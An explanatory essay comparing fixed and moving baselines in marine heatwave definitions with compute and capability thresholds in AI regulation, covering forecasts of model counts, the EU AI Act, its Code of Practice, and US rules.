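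Saturation became a problem at sea before it did on land because sea temperatures vary less. Amaya, Jacox and colleagues (2023), in *Marine heatwaves need clear definitions so coastal communities can adapt*, put a typical heat wave at about 5 °C above usual on land and 1 or 2 °C above usual at sea. If, for example, daily temperatures have a standard deviation of 4 °C on land and 1 °C at sea, a 1 °C rise in the average increases the share of hot days from 10% to 15% on land and from 10% to 39% at sea. The air over land has warmed faster than the sea surface, but not by enough to offset this difference in variability.

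Oceanographers had no standard definition of a marine heat wave until 2016, when *A hierarchical approach to defining marine heatwaves*, by Hobday, Alexander and colleagues, proposed one. Under this definition, a marine heat wave lasts at least five days, with temperatures above the 90th percentile for the time of year. The percentile for each date comes from an eleven-day window around that date in each year of a thirty-year historical baseline, which gives 330 readings. Two hot spells of at least five days each count as one event if the gap between them is no more than two days. Five hot days, two cool days and six hot days therefore make one heat wave of thirteen days, but a gap of four cool days would make it two heat waves.

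Hobday and colleagues chose a five-day minimum after testing other lengths. A shorter minimum produced far more events in the tropics than elsewhere, and a longer one left many regions with fewer than one a year. They used a percentile instead of a fixed number of degrees because temperatures vary more in some seas than in others, as they do on land. Their definition also includes marine heat waves in winter, since some seaweeds reproduce in the cold months and their young are sensitive to warmth.

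The definition caught on quickly, and more than 800 studies have used it. Researchers nearly always kept the baseline fixed. Smith and colleagues looked at the first 100 results for "marine heatwaves" on Google Scholar and found that 96 used only a fixed baseline.

Amaya and his co-authors, a task force at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), argued in *Nature* in April 2023 that a fixed baseline would eventually leave much of the ocean in a "perpetual heatwave", and that people would stop paying attention to a warning that never ended. In their view, a heat wave should be exceptional by definition.

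Their best example is the Gulf of Maine, one of the fastest-warming bodies of water on Earth. An official US report, using a fixed baseline, stated that the gulf had been in a marine heat wave for more than 80% of 2021. They wrote that a fisheries manager who read only that could reasonably picture a rapid series of hot spells with brief returns to normal. But the manager couldn't tell from that figure whether the gulf had more hot spells or had simply become warmer. According to the formula, a rise of about 2.1*σ* in the average temperature is enough to put 80% of days above the old threshold, even if temperatures vary around the average just as they did before.

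A temporary hot spell and lasting warming call for different responses. A fishing fleet can wait out a hot spell in port for a few weeks. If the water has warmed permanently, the fleet may need to find new fishing grounds or catch different species, with new permits and gear.

Amaya and colleagues therefore wanted to keep the term "marine heatwave" for events measured against a moving baseline. They proposed "long-term temperature trends" for the gradual warming and "total heat exposure" for the two combined. They compared the three, respectively, to a storm surge, the slow rise in sea level beneath it, and the height of the water that reaches the houses. They also accepted that fixed thresholds suit some questions, such as whether water is hot enough to bleach corals.

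Alex Sen Gupta and other oceanographers replied that year that the change would confuse the public and hide growing harm. Smith and colleagues recount the exchange and summarise the evidence for the objection. Reports of mass deaths among marine animals, coral bleaching and losses of habitat-forming species such as kelp have become more frequent and more severe. In 2022 marine heat waves forced a $150 million snow crab fishery to close for the first time. Heat wave counts rise along with these losses when the baseline is fixed, but not when the warming is removed.

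That is a serious objection, though the match is only qualitative. Any rising series would match a rising record of damage in this sense, and closer monitoring may account for part of the increase in reports. Amaya's group also wanted to keep the fixed count but call it total heat exposure. The real disagreement was about which number should have the name that newspapers and fisheries managers already knew.

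In the Mediterranean, fixed and moving baselines can give very different results. Rosselló, Pascual and Combes (2023), in *Assessing marine heat waves in the Mediterranean Sea*, applied the 2016 definition to satellite data and 22 climate models, comparing a fixed baseline of 1982–2001 with a moving baseline of the twenty years before each year studied. They would have preferred thirty-year baselines, but satellite records begin in 1982, so a thirty-year moving baseline would have produced no results before 2012.

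| Mediterranean heat wave days per year | Fixed baseline (1982–2001) | Moving baseline (previous 20 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Observed average, 2002–2021 | 89.0 | 43.1 |
| Observed trend, 2002–2021 | up 5.22 days each year | no significant trend |
| Models for 2050, low emissions | at least 188.9 in 90% of models | roughly constant over the century, with a slight decline |
| Models for 2050, high emissions | at least 239.5 in 90% of models | roughly constant over the century, with a slight rise |

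Even if emissions fall rapidly, nine in ten models project that the Mediterranean will be in a heat wave for more than half of 2050, measured against a 1982–2001 baseline. These projections may be somewhat high, since the observed counts have mostly been below the middle of the model range. But the satellite record alone clearly shows that heat wave days are increasing against that baseline.

The fixed baseline also makes memorable events stand out less. In 2003, extreme heat over Europe also warmed the Mediterranean. Against a moving baseline, that year's marine heat wave was the sea's greatest by every measure in the study. Against the fixed baseline, 2012, 2014, 2015, 2016 and 2018 all had more heat wave days than 2003, largely because the whole sea had warmed since then.

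The lag appears in these data too. Without the five-day minimum, 18.2% of days exceeded the moving threshold, nearly twice the expected 10%. The Mediterranean warmed by 0.04 °C a year, and the middle of a twenty-year baseline is 10.5 years back, so the sea was on average about 0.42 °C warmer than its baseline. The formula gives 18% for this gap if daily temperatures have a spread of a little over 1 °C.

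Rosselló and colleagues conclude that only a moving baseline can keep marine heat waves consistently rare, and their figures support this. The figures also show that a moving baseline can obscure long-term warming. Under high emissions, the models' average temperature for the Mediterranean in 2100 is 24.3 °C, about four degrees above the 20.2 °C observed in 1992–2021, yet the average heat wave stays about 1.6 °C above its moving baseline throughout the century. Under low emissions, the number of heat wave days drifts downwards once the warming levels off, although the water remains warmer than it is today.

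In December 2024, members of both camps published *Baseline matters* together. Its eighteen authors include Amaya and Sen Gupta, and also Hobday, who led the work on the 2016 definition. They agree that no single baseline works for every purpose, and match each kind to the questions it suits.

| Purpose | Baseline |
|---|---|
| Estimating the risk to species that adapt slowly, or how much climate change has raised the odds of extreme heat | Fixed |
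| Estimating the risk to species that adapt quickly, or finding the local causes of a hot spell | Moving, recalculated every year |
| Separating the effect of average warming from that of more variable weather | Detrended |
| Studying a species whose rate of adaptation is known or assumed | Raised at that species' own rate |
| Forecasts and other near-term services | Updated every ten years |

Where nobody knows how fast a species can adapt, the authors think caution favours a fixed baseline. They advise decision-makers to consider several baselines together, as best and worst cases, and ask researchers to state which one they used and how it affects their conclusions. They could not agree on terminology, so the paper uses "marine heatwave" with every baseline.

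The paper also describes how adding levels above the original threshold can postpone saturation without moving the baseline. Hobday and others did this in 2018 with a scale that measures heat in multiples of the distance between the average and the 90th percentile. The second category begins at twice that distance and the third at three times. By the formula, when the average has risen by 2*σ*, 76% of days pass the original threshold, but only 29% reach the second category and 3% the third. NOAA's Coral Reef Watch has done something similar with its coral bleaching alerts, adding three levels for heat more extreme than its old scale was designed to describe.

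## What happens to fixed compute thresholds as AI training grows?

Heat thresholds usually take decades to saturate, but an AI threshold can saturate within a few years because the best models' abilities and training compute both grow several-fold each year.

### How fast the frontier moves

METR expresses a model's ability as a length of time. It pays specialists to carry out tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, and the model usually finishes them several times faster than a person would.

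In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A year holds 3.3 such doublings, and 2^3.3 is about 10. A baseline set at the best model of a year ago therefore lies about ten times below the frontier. (Going from one hour to 27 in twenty months works out at a factor of seven a year, so the pace has probably picked up, although the two figures come from different tasks.)

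The yearly factor of ten looks fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, which puts the yearly factor between about eight and thirteen. The horizons themselves are less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the error is the same every year, it cancels out in a rule that compares this year's model with last year's, but not in one that triggers at a fixed horizon, such as forty hours.

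It is harder to say how much more ability a tenfold increase represents. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

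Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that real work is far messier than METR's tasks. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, estimates matched to METR's chart are 33 times OpenAI's own figure for work inside the company and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the chart would suggest. A rule with a moving baseline has to name its measure because two measures of AI ability may not show the same progress, unlike two sound thermometers in the same street, which will show the same warming.

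Training compute at least has an agreed unit. *Trends in AI* (2026), a set of estimates from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, puts the growth of training compute at five times a year since 2020 (with a 90% interval of four to six times), or a doubling every 5.2 months. The compute used to train the five largest models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020.

This growth may slow because part of it comes from longer training runs, whose length has been growing by 1.4 times a year. Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach about nine months by around 2027, beyond which extending them makes little economic sense. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else made up the difference, compute growth would fall from five times a year to about 3.6 times.

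### How many models will exceed a fixed threshold?

The number of notable models that had passed a threshold of 10^23 FLOP grew from two at the end of 2020 to 54 at the end of 2023 and 156 by May 2025. The May 2025 count rises to at least 324 when it includes models too obscure to count as notable.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the same process for higher thresholds up to 2028. They used Epoch AI's database of notable models, which admits a model if it is, for example, highly cited, expensive to train or widely used. They fitted their forecast to 296 models from 2017–2023 and left out 2024 because the entries were still incomplete. The forecast starts with all the computing that the world devotes to AI and divides it up:

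1. **Total compute.** Training compute in the database had grown 6.3 times a year. A separate estimate, built up from the number of chips, their efficiency and the share used for AI, gave 3.4 times. Kumar and Manning gave the lower figure three times the weight, for a median of about 4.1.
2. **Share for training.** They assigned 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running models, experiments and other uses.
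3. **The largest run.** They let the largest model take between 5% and 50% of each year's training compute. The middle of their distribution is about 16%.
4. **The other models.** In past data, models ten times as large received about ten times as much compute in total. Models within a factor of ten of the largest therefore get about 90% of the training budget, and models in the next tenfold band get about 9%.
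5. **The count.** A program draws models at random from each band until it has spent that band's budget. Kumar and Manning ran it 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs.

| Median forecast | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 90% interval for 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models so far above 10^25 FLOP | 23 | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 | 103–306 |
| All models so far above 10^26 FLOP | 0 | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 | 45–148 |
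| All models so far above 10^27 FLOP | 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 27 | 9–56 |
| That year's new models within a factor of ten of the largest run | 31 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 | 7–35 |

The EU's AI Act uses the 10^25 threshold, and a US export rule of January 2025 used 10^26. The bottom row is for what Kumar and Manning call a frontier-connected threshold, a limit set as a fraction of the largest training run to date.

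The table makes the frontier-connected threshold look better than it should, because that threshold's row counts one year's models while the other rows are cumulative. The yearly increases in the top row allow a fair comparison. About 22 new models pass 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and 48 in 2028, against 14 and 15 for the frontier-connected threshold. The difference is still large, but by 2028 it is a factor of three rather than the factor of eleven given by the cumulative count.

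The steady count of 14–16 also follows almost directly from the assumptions. If the largest run uses 16% of a year's training compute, and the average model within a factor of ten of it is 40% as large, that average model uses 6.4% of the year's compute. Together, the models in this band use 90%, so there are about 90/6.4, or 14, of them. Total compute could grow twofold or tenfold a year without changing the count, as long as the largest run's share stayed the same. If that share fell to 5%, the same calculation would give 45 models.

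So the forecast's accuracy depends on the concentration of AI training staying roughly where it was. Past counts give this assumption some support. The database has 7 models within a factor of ten of the largest run in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023, with no obvious trend. But the median for 2024 is 31, because the forecast takes OpenAI's GPT-4o as that year's largest model, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly less than Google's Gemini Ultra had used the year before. When the largest run stops growing, other developers catch up and more models fall within a factor of ten of it.

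Kumar and Manning tested their method by "predicting" the counts for 2020–2023, and every actual count fell inside the 90% interval. They call this considerable evidence for the forecast, but it seems weaker because they had fitted the method to the same years.

### What the counts show so far

Epoch AI published *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) a month later. It projected the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and training time, then estimated the number of notable models and how their training compute would be distributed below that maximum. The median forecast was around 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's 24. By 2030, the median was 235, with 61 if investment stalled and 528 if it boomed. Because both forecasts draw on the same database, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used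 independent data.

Newer data provide a check on Kumar and Manning's estimates of compute growth. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the total capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Capacity is not quite the same as use, but this figure is closer to Kumar and Manning's lower estimate than to their median of 4.1. If the median is too high, so are their counts for the fixed thresholds.

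The models themselves are harder to count. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and 22 more that it thought were probably below but could not rule out. It marked only nine of the 33 compute estimates as high-precision. Kumar and Manning's interval for the end of that year was 32 to 64 models, so the list is compatible with their forecast but is a weak test of it.

Where developers published too little, Epoch AI often estimated training compute from test scores. It checked this method on models whose compute it knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, for instance, used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the estimate from its scores was 1.5 × 10^25, which would have wrongly placed it above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

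Training compute has since become harder to estimate. Ritchie (2026) points out in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that almost none of the past year's leading models has even a rough public estimate of its training compute. The estimates researchers do have can be wrong by as much as a factor of 30. Nobody outside the companies and a few regulators can say how many models exceed 10^25 FLOP in December 2026, or whether the forecast of 77 for the end of the year is about right.

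### When a model drops out

A frontier-connected threshold keeps the count steady by letting older models go. Suppose a model is the largest in the world when its developer releases it. If the largest run grows by a factor *g* each year, the model falls out of a factor-of-ten threshold after

12 × log 10 / log *g* months

If the compute used for the largest training run grows fourfold a year, a model that starts at the top will have less than a tenth of the largest run's compute after about 20 months, or about 17 months if growth is fivefold. Epoch AI recommended the range of four to five in 2024 as a baseline for future growth. Most models start below the top and reach the one-tenth mark sooner. A model that used a third as much compute as the largest run would reach it in nine or ten months.

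The model is no less dangerous than when it came out. If it could help a novice make a pathogen then, it still can. It may also be easier to get hold of, since Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. Anyone who wants safeguards on that ability has a strong reason to object to a threshold that removes them on a schedule.

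Careful drafting can reduce this problem. In the version that Kumar and Manning describe, a regulator identifies the largest existing model at the start of each quarter. Extra reporting requirements then apply to any model trained during the next three months that is at least a tenth as large. This rule classifies each model once, and the requirements can last as long as the model is in use.

But the same objection then applies to the next developer. Suppose the rule covers a model trained with a record 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Twenty months later, a competitor uses the same compute and better methods to train a somewhat more capable model, which the rule doesn't cover. A company could avoid the duties by staying a year and a half behind the leader.

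The date of the comparison matters too, because the record can grow a lot during a training run. If it grows fivefold a year, it grows by a factor of 3.3 over a nine-month run. A run planned at 20% of the record when it starts, well above the threshold, could be at about 6% when it ends, well below it. The quarterly version doesn't specify whether a run belongs to the quarter in which it starts or ends.

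Kumar and Manning note that a stable count may suit the regulators who enforce the rule. They add that the choice also depends on whether a model's risk comes from its absolute compute or from its position relative to the frontier. This second consideration matters more, because a predictable caseload helps a regulator plan its staffing but is a poor reason to stop checking models that are as dangerous as the ones it checked last year.

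### Two opposite pulls on the same number

The level of ability that corresponds to a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP rises over time, because better methods get more out of the same compute. Epoch AI had to allow for this when it estimated compute from test scores, because newer models generally reach the same score with less compute than older ones.

Developers can also improve a model's performance after training by letting it compute for longer before it answers. A threshold based on training compute does not count this extra computing. Epoch AI left such "reasoning" models out of its score-based estimates because the usual link between training compute and performance may not hold for them.

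A regulator therefore has to lower the threshold over time to keep it tied to the same level of ability, or raise it to keep covering the same number of models. Suppose that each year, better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds, while the largest training run grows fivefold.

| Years from now | Threshold for constant ability (FLOP) | Threshold left alone (FLOP) | Threshold at a tenth of the largest run (FLOP) |
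|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 10^25 | 1.25 × 10^27 |

The ratio between the outer two columns grows fifteenfold each year (three times five). After three years the rising threshold is more than 3,000 times the falling one.

In the middle column, the regulator has more and more models to check and, worse, the list leaves out some of the models the rule was written for. By the third year, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP can do what once took 2.7 × 10^26, so every model on the list is far more capable than those the threshold was meant to catch. Models with the original worrying ability can be trained with as little as a twenty-seventh of the compute, which puts them below the threshold.

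Calls to lower the threshold come mainly from people who want to prevent dangerous abilities from appearing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, argued in *Time* magazine in 2023 for an international ceiling on training compute that would fall as algorithms became more efficient. The ceiling would move in order to hold AI to a fixed level of ability. As it fell, it would apply to more developers, including universities and small firms, and it would become harder to enforce because smaller training runs need fewer chips and are easier to hide.

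The main argument for raising the threshold is that it would limit regulators' workload. Epoch AI concluded that any rule based on training compute would have to cover a great many models or raise its threshold over time. Kumar and Manning suggest adding staff and placing lighter duties on less risky models, rather than excluding models altogether.

Several kinds of threshold rise automatically as training runs grow. A frontier-connected threshold is defined by distance from the largest run. A threshold can also be based on rank. Epoch AI labels a model "frontier" if it was among the top five by training compute when it was released, and separately labels any model above a fixed 10^23 FLOP "large-scale". In 2024, the machine learning researcher Sara Hooker proposed percentile thresholds, which would pick out the top few per cent of models, much as a weather service picks out the hottest tenth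 of days.

A percentile works well for temperatures because everyone agrees on how many days July has, but there is no agreed count of AI models. In May 2025, the top 5% of models above 10^23 FLOP would have been about 16 models counting all 324, or about 8 counting only the 156 notable ones. The count also depends on what qualifies as one model. Epoch AI treats the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as a single model because R1 is V3 with further training, but a law might count them separately.

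Many new small models would also tighten a percentile threshold. If the number of models doubles and all the new ones are small, the top 5% holds twice as many models, so the rule covers some that were previously below the threshold, even though those models have not changed.

### Which models form the baseline?

Every threshold that follows the frontier depends on knowing where the frontier is, but developers keep their strongest models private for months. METR's published time horizons cover only public models, and METR warns against treating them as a complete record of the most capable models.

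Leaving out the internal models can change the apparent trend as well as the level. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually deep access to the company's data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises its finding that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at the public models could still have argued that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace.

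Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

The same gap affects compute. The largest known training run in Epoch AI's list is that of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the record has since grown fivefold a year, it reached about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026. A threshold set at a tenth of the record would then be 5 × 10^25 FLOP based on the known record and 5 × 10^26 based on the trend. A model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP would be covered under the first threshold but not the second.

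Basing the threshold on public models alone is the more cautious choice, because a lower compute record means a lower threshold, so the rule covers more models. It also prevents a secret training run from raising the threshold and exempting other developers' models. But a rule that applies only on release would not cover internal models, which may be the most dangerous. Kumar and Manning's forecast also leaves them out, because it counts only released models.

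A developer can compare its planned run with a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP without knowing anything about its competitors. To use a frontier-connected threshold, such as a tenth of the largest run, it needs to know how much compute its competitors used, which they keep secret. A regulator could collect the figures in confidence and announce the threshold each quarter, but if the threshold is exactly a tenth of the largest run, anyone can multiply by ten to find the size of that run. The regulator would have to round the threshold heavily to prevent this.

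## Which laws define frontier AI by comparison with the best existing models?

The European Union's AI Act defines its most heavily regulated class of models by comparison with the most advanced models. It also sets a fixed threshold for training compute, which in practice determines which developers have to report to the regulator. California and New York rely on a fixed compute threshold. A US export rule of January 2025 combined a fixed threshold with a comparison, but the government dropped it before companies had to comply.

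### The EU's definition and its number

The AI Act applies to general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model usually qualifies if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission based this threshold on existing models. It had proposed a lower one, but raised it after deciding that several small models in its sample were unrepresentative because academic groups and non-profits had made them for research.

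The EU AI Act sets a relative threshold for models with "systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. Developers of these models must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

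The European Commission expects the level of capability required by the definition to change as capabilities increase, and does not consider it "a fixed level of capabilities". The definition contains no date, so a lawyer might argue that it instead means the most advanced models of 2024, when the Act became law. The Commission will base its enforcement on its guidelines, although they do not bind developers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

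A developer may not know whether its model matches the most advanced ones, so Article 51 adds an absolute threshold. If a model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that it has high-impact capabilities. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. Since developers allocate compute in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run begins. A developer can therefore notify the Commission months before it has a finished model to test.

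Until the Commission adopts further tests, only compute triggers notification. If a developer used better methods to match the leading models with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the model would fit the definition, but the developer would not have to report it. The Commission could still designate the model as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

When designating models, the Commission can also consider a model's reach. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This is another absolute number, and a popular model could meet it long after falling behind the frontier.

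### How a developer can contest the classification

Suppose that a company plans a training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP in December 2026. Its model will pass the fixed threshold, but the company expects it to be much weaker than the best models. The procedure goes like this:

1. The company notifies the Commission, giving its compute estimate and explaining how it made it.
2. With the notification, it can argue that the model will not have high-impact capabilities. The evidence can include forecasts of the model's test scores.
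3. The Commission considers whether the model is among the most advanced at the time of notification. It looks at test scores and at how far the training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.
4. If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it sends the company a draft decision and hears its reply.
5. If it accepts them, the extra duties end when it informs the company. The company must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

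The company's duties still apply while the Commission considers its objection. The company must supply the evidence, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law firm's commentary published by Technology's Legal Edge, notes that it is hard to show that unexpected abilities will not emerge in a model. It adds that the Commission has broad leeway to decide which models count as the most advanced.

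A company cannot get a model exempted from the class by promising good safeguards, such as filtering out dangerous answers, because in the Commission's view the model still poses the risk the safeguards are meant to reduce.

Models therefore enter the class by exceeding the fixed threshold, and some of them are then exempted through the comparison. In 2024, a training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP was about half the size of GPT-4o's. If the largest run has since grown as fast as Epoch AI's trend implies, a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP is about 0.4% of the largest in December 2026. As more models exceed the fixed threshold, more developers have a good case for an exemption, and the Commission has to decide each case individually.

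The Commission compares a model with those that exist at notification, which makes the rule a little stricter because the best models can improve a good deal during a training run. A model forecast to match the best models at notification will probably trail the best when it comes out.

A model already in the class does not obviously leave it by falling behind the frontier. *Article 52*, from the same European Commission text, lets a developer present its arguments with the notification and request reassessment after six months, the latter only if the Commission designated the model. A model that entered through the compute threshold has no equivalent route, so it seems to keep its duties after newer models overtake it. The frontier-connected threshold could release such a model after a year or two. The EU rule avoids that release, although a competitor who builds an equally capable model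 two years later may still obtain an exemption.

The Act's definition of systemic risk has a more basic problem, because it covers only risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models. Suppose the leading models in one year can help a novice make a pathogen. Read literally, the definition covers that risk while those models lead, but may no longer cover it once newer models can do far more, even though the danger would be no smaller. The Commission adds, however, that the level should depend on how "risks evolve", which gives it some room to avoid this result.

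The Commission also needs a way to measure how advanced a model is. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), written for the Commission's research service, suggests combining the results of many existing benchmarks. It uses principal components analysis, a statistical method that finds the few combinations of scores that best account for the differences between models. For example, if models that do well in mathematics also tend to do well in coding and science, one combined score can replace the three. The Commission could then rank models on a common scale, but it would still have to decide how close to the top a model must be to count as one of the most advanced.

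### Who can change the number?

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold when necessary for it to "reflect the state of the art". The Commission can do so through a delegated act, a form of secondary law that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block but do not have to negotiate. The threshold is therefore a fixed number between amendments, and the Commission must keep it up to date, much as the Met Office does with its county thresholds.

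The Act does not specify whether the threshold should go up or down. It gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to change it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it because it makes computing cheaper. Since the threshold stands in for a comparison with the frontier, and the largest training runs keep growing, the most natural reading of "the state of the art" is that the threshold should rise.

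*EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, partly to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported revising it too. The Commission planned to brief member states that September.

LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal Commission note in February 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and gave work on the criteria for systemic risk a lower priority. That order is a little worrying, because a higher threshold would exempt more models from notification before the Commission had better ways to find the dangerous ones among them.

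By April the Commission still had not committed to a change. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the coming months. The EU then amended other parts of the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, but the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP.

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules, including with fines. Its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

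### Comparisons in the EU Code of Practice

Developers can sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the Act. The Code's safety and security chapter applies to models with systemic risk and adds two comparisons.

The first concerns signatories' promise to protect their models against unauthorised access and copying. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, a model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download. This is presumably because a thief gains little by stealing a closed model, whose developer keeps the parameters private, when a better one is free.

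This baseline moves with the best open-weight model, which may be well behind the best model overall. A single developer can raise it for everyone by releasing a stronger open-weight model, and every signatory with a weaker closed model can then immediately drop this commitment. Unlike a climate normal, which falls when a region cools, this baseline cannot easily fall, because nobody can recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

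The exemption is easiest to apply when one model is better than another at everything. An open model might be better at mathematics and programming while a closed one knows more about viruses, and the Code gives no method for deciding whether the closed model's capabilities are inferior. Comparing the models separately for each serious risk would be the cautious approach. The exemption also covers only security, so a developer who no longer has to guard a model against theft must still take measures against its misuse.

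The second comparison reduces the work for models that are no more dangerous than one already judged safe. The Code calls the earlier model a safe reference model. To qualify for lighter duties, the new model must meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm in question.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and small gains that do not materially increase the risk.
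- Nothing known about its design, abilities or safeguards suggests a materially greater risk.

The developer can then skip independent outside evaluators and some regular updates to its safety report. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk about the Code, gives the example of a company that trains three models called Opus, Sonnet and Haiku at the same time. If the company can show that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet, it does not have to repeat the whole assessment for Sonnet.

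A developer can rarely use a competitor's closed model as the reference, because it must know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes a developer has this knowledge of its own models and of models for which it can see everything a full assessment would require, including the parameters. So a company cannot normally get lighter duties by pointing out that a rival has released an equally dangerous model.

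A reference model must usually have completed the full assessment and been found to have acceptable risks. This makes it harder for risk to grow through a chain of small steps. If model B is slightly more capable than model A and qualifies for lighter duties by comparison with A, B has not completed the full assessment and apparently cannot serve as the reference for model C. The developer has to compare C with A, and the accumulated difference may be too large for C to qualify for lighter duties.

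As an exception, models already on the market when the Code came out in July 2025 can serve as references without a full assessment, unless there are other reasons to think their risks are unacceptable. The baseline for these models is fixed because no model released later can join the group.

The Code also asks developers to define levels of capability for each major risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. If a model reaches the top level, the developer has to add another above it, but the lower levels and their safeguards can stay the same. Oceanographers similarly added higher levels when marine heat waves became too common for one threshold to be informative.

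### The US export rule

In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. Most of it concerned exports of advanced chips, but it also introduced the first US export controls on the parameters of AI models. Companies would need a licence to send the most powerful closed models to many countries.

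The control started at 10^26 operations. It did not apply to open-weight models, or to closed models less powerful than the most powerful open-weight one. If "powerful" is measured by training compute, and *C* is the compute of the largest open-weight model, the rule comes down to one threshold:

threshold = max(10^26, *C*)

When the rule came out, the largest well-documented open-weight model was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This was below the rule's fixed number, so the fixed number was the threshold. If someone had later published the weights of a model trained with 4 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would have risen to that level without any action by the department.

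India's heat wave rule also combines a fixed minimum with a moving baseline, but a temperature of 45 °C or more counts as a heat wave whatever the baseline. The export rule had no such upper limit, so closed models weaker than the best open-weight model would have been exempt however dangerous that open-weight model became.

This makes sense for an export control, because a licence cannot keep a capability from a foreign government that can already download it. It makes less sense for safeguards against misuse by individuals, because a company's filters can still stop a customer who would not know how to run an open-weight model with the same capability.

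The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies would have had to comply with most of it. As a result, nobody saw how the Commerce Department would have decided which of two models was more powerful.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any used for later fine-tuning. This threshold is absolute, so a model can qualify without being close to the best existing models. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which is also an absolute threshold.

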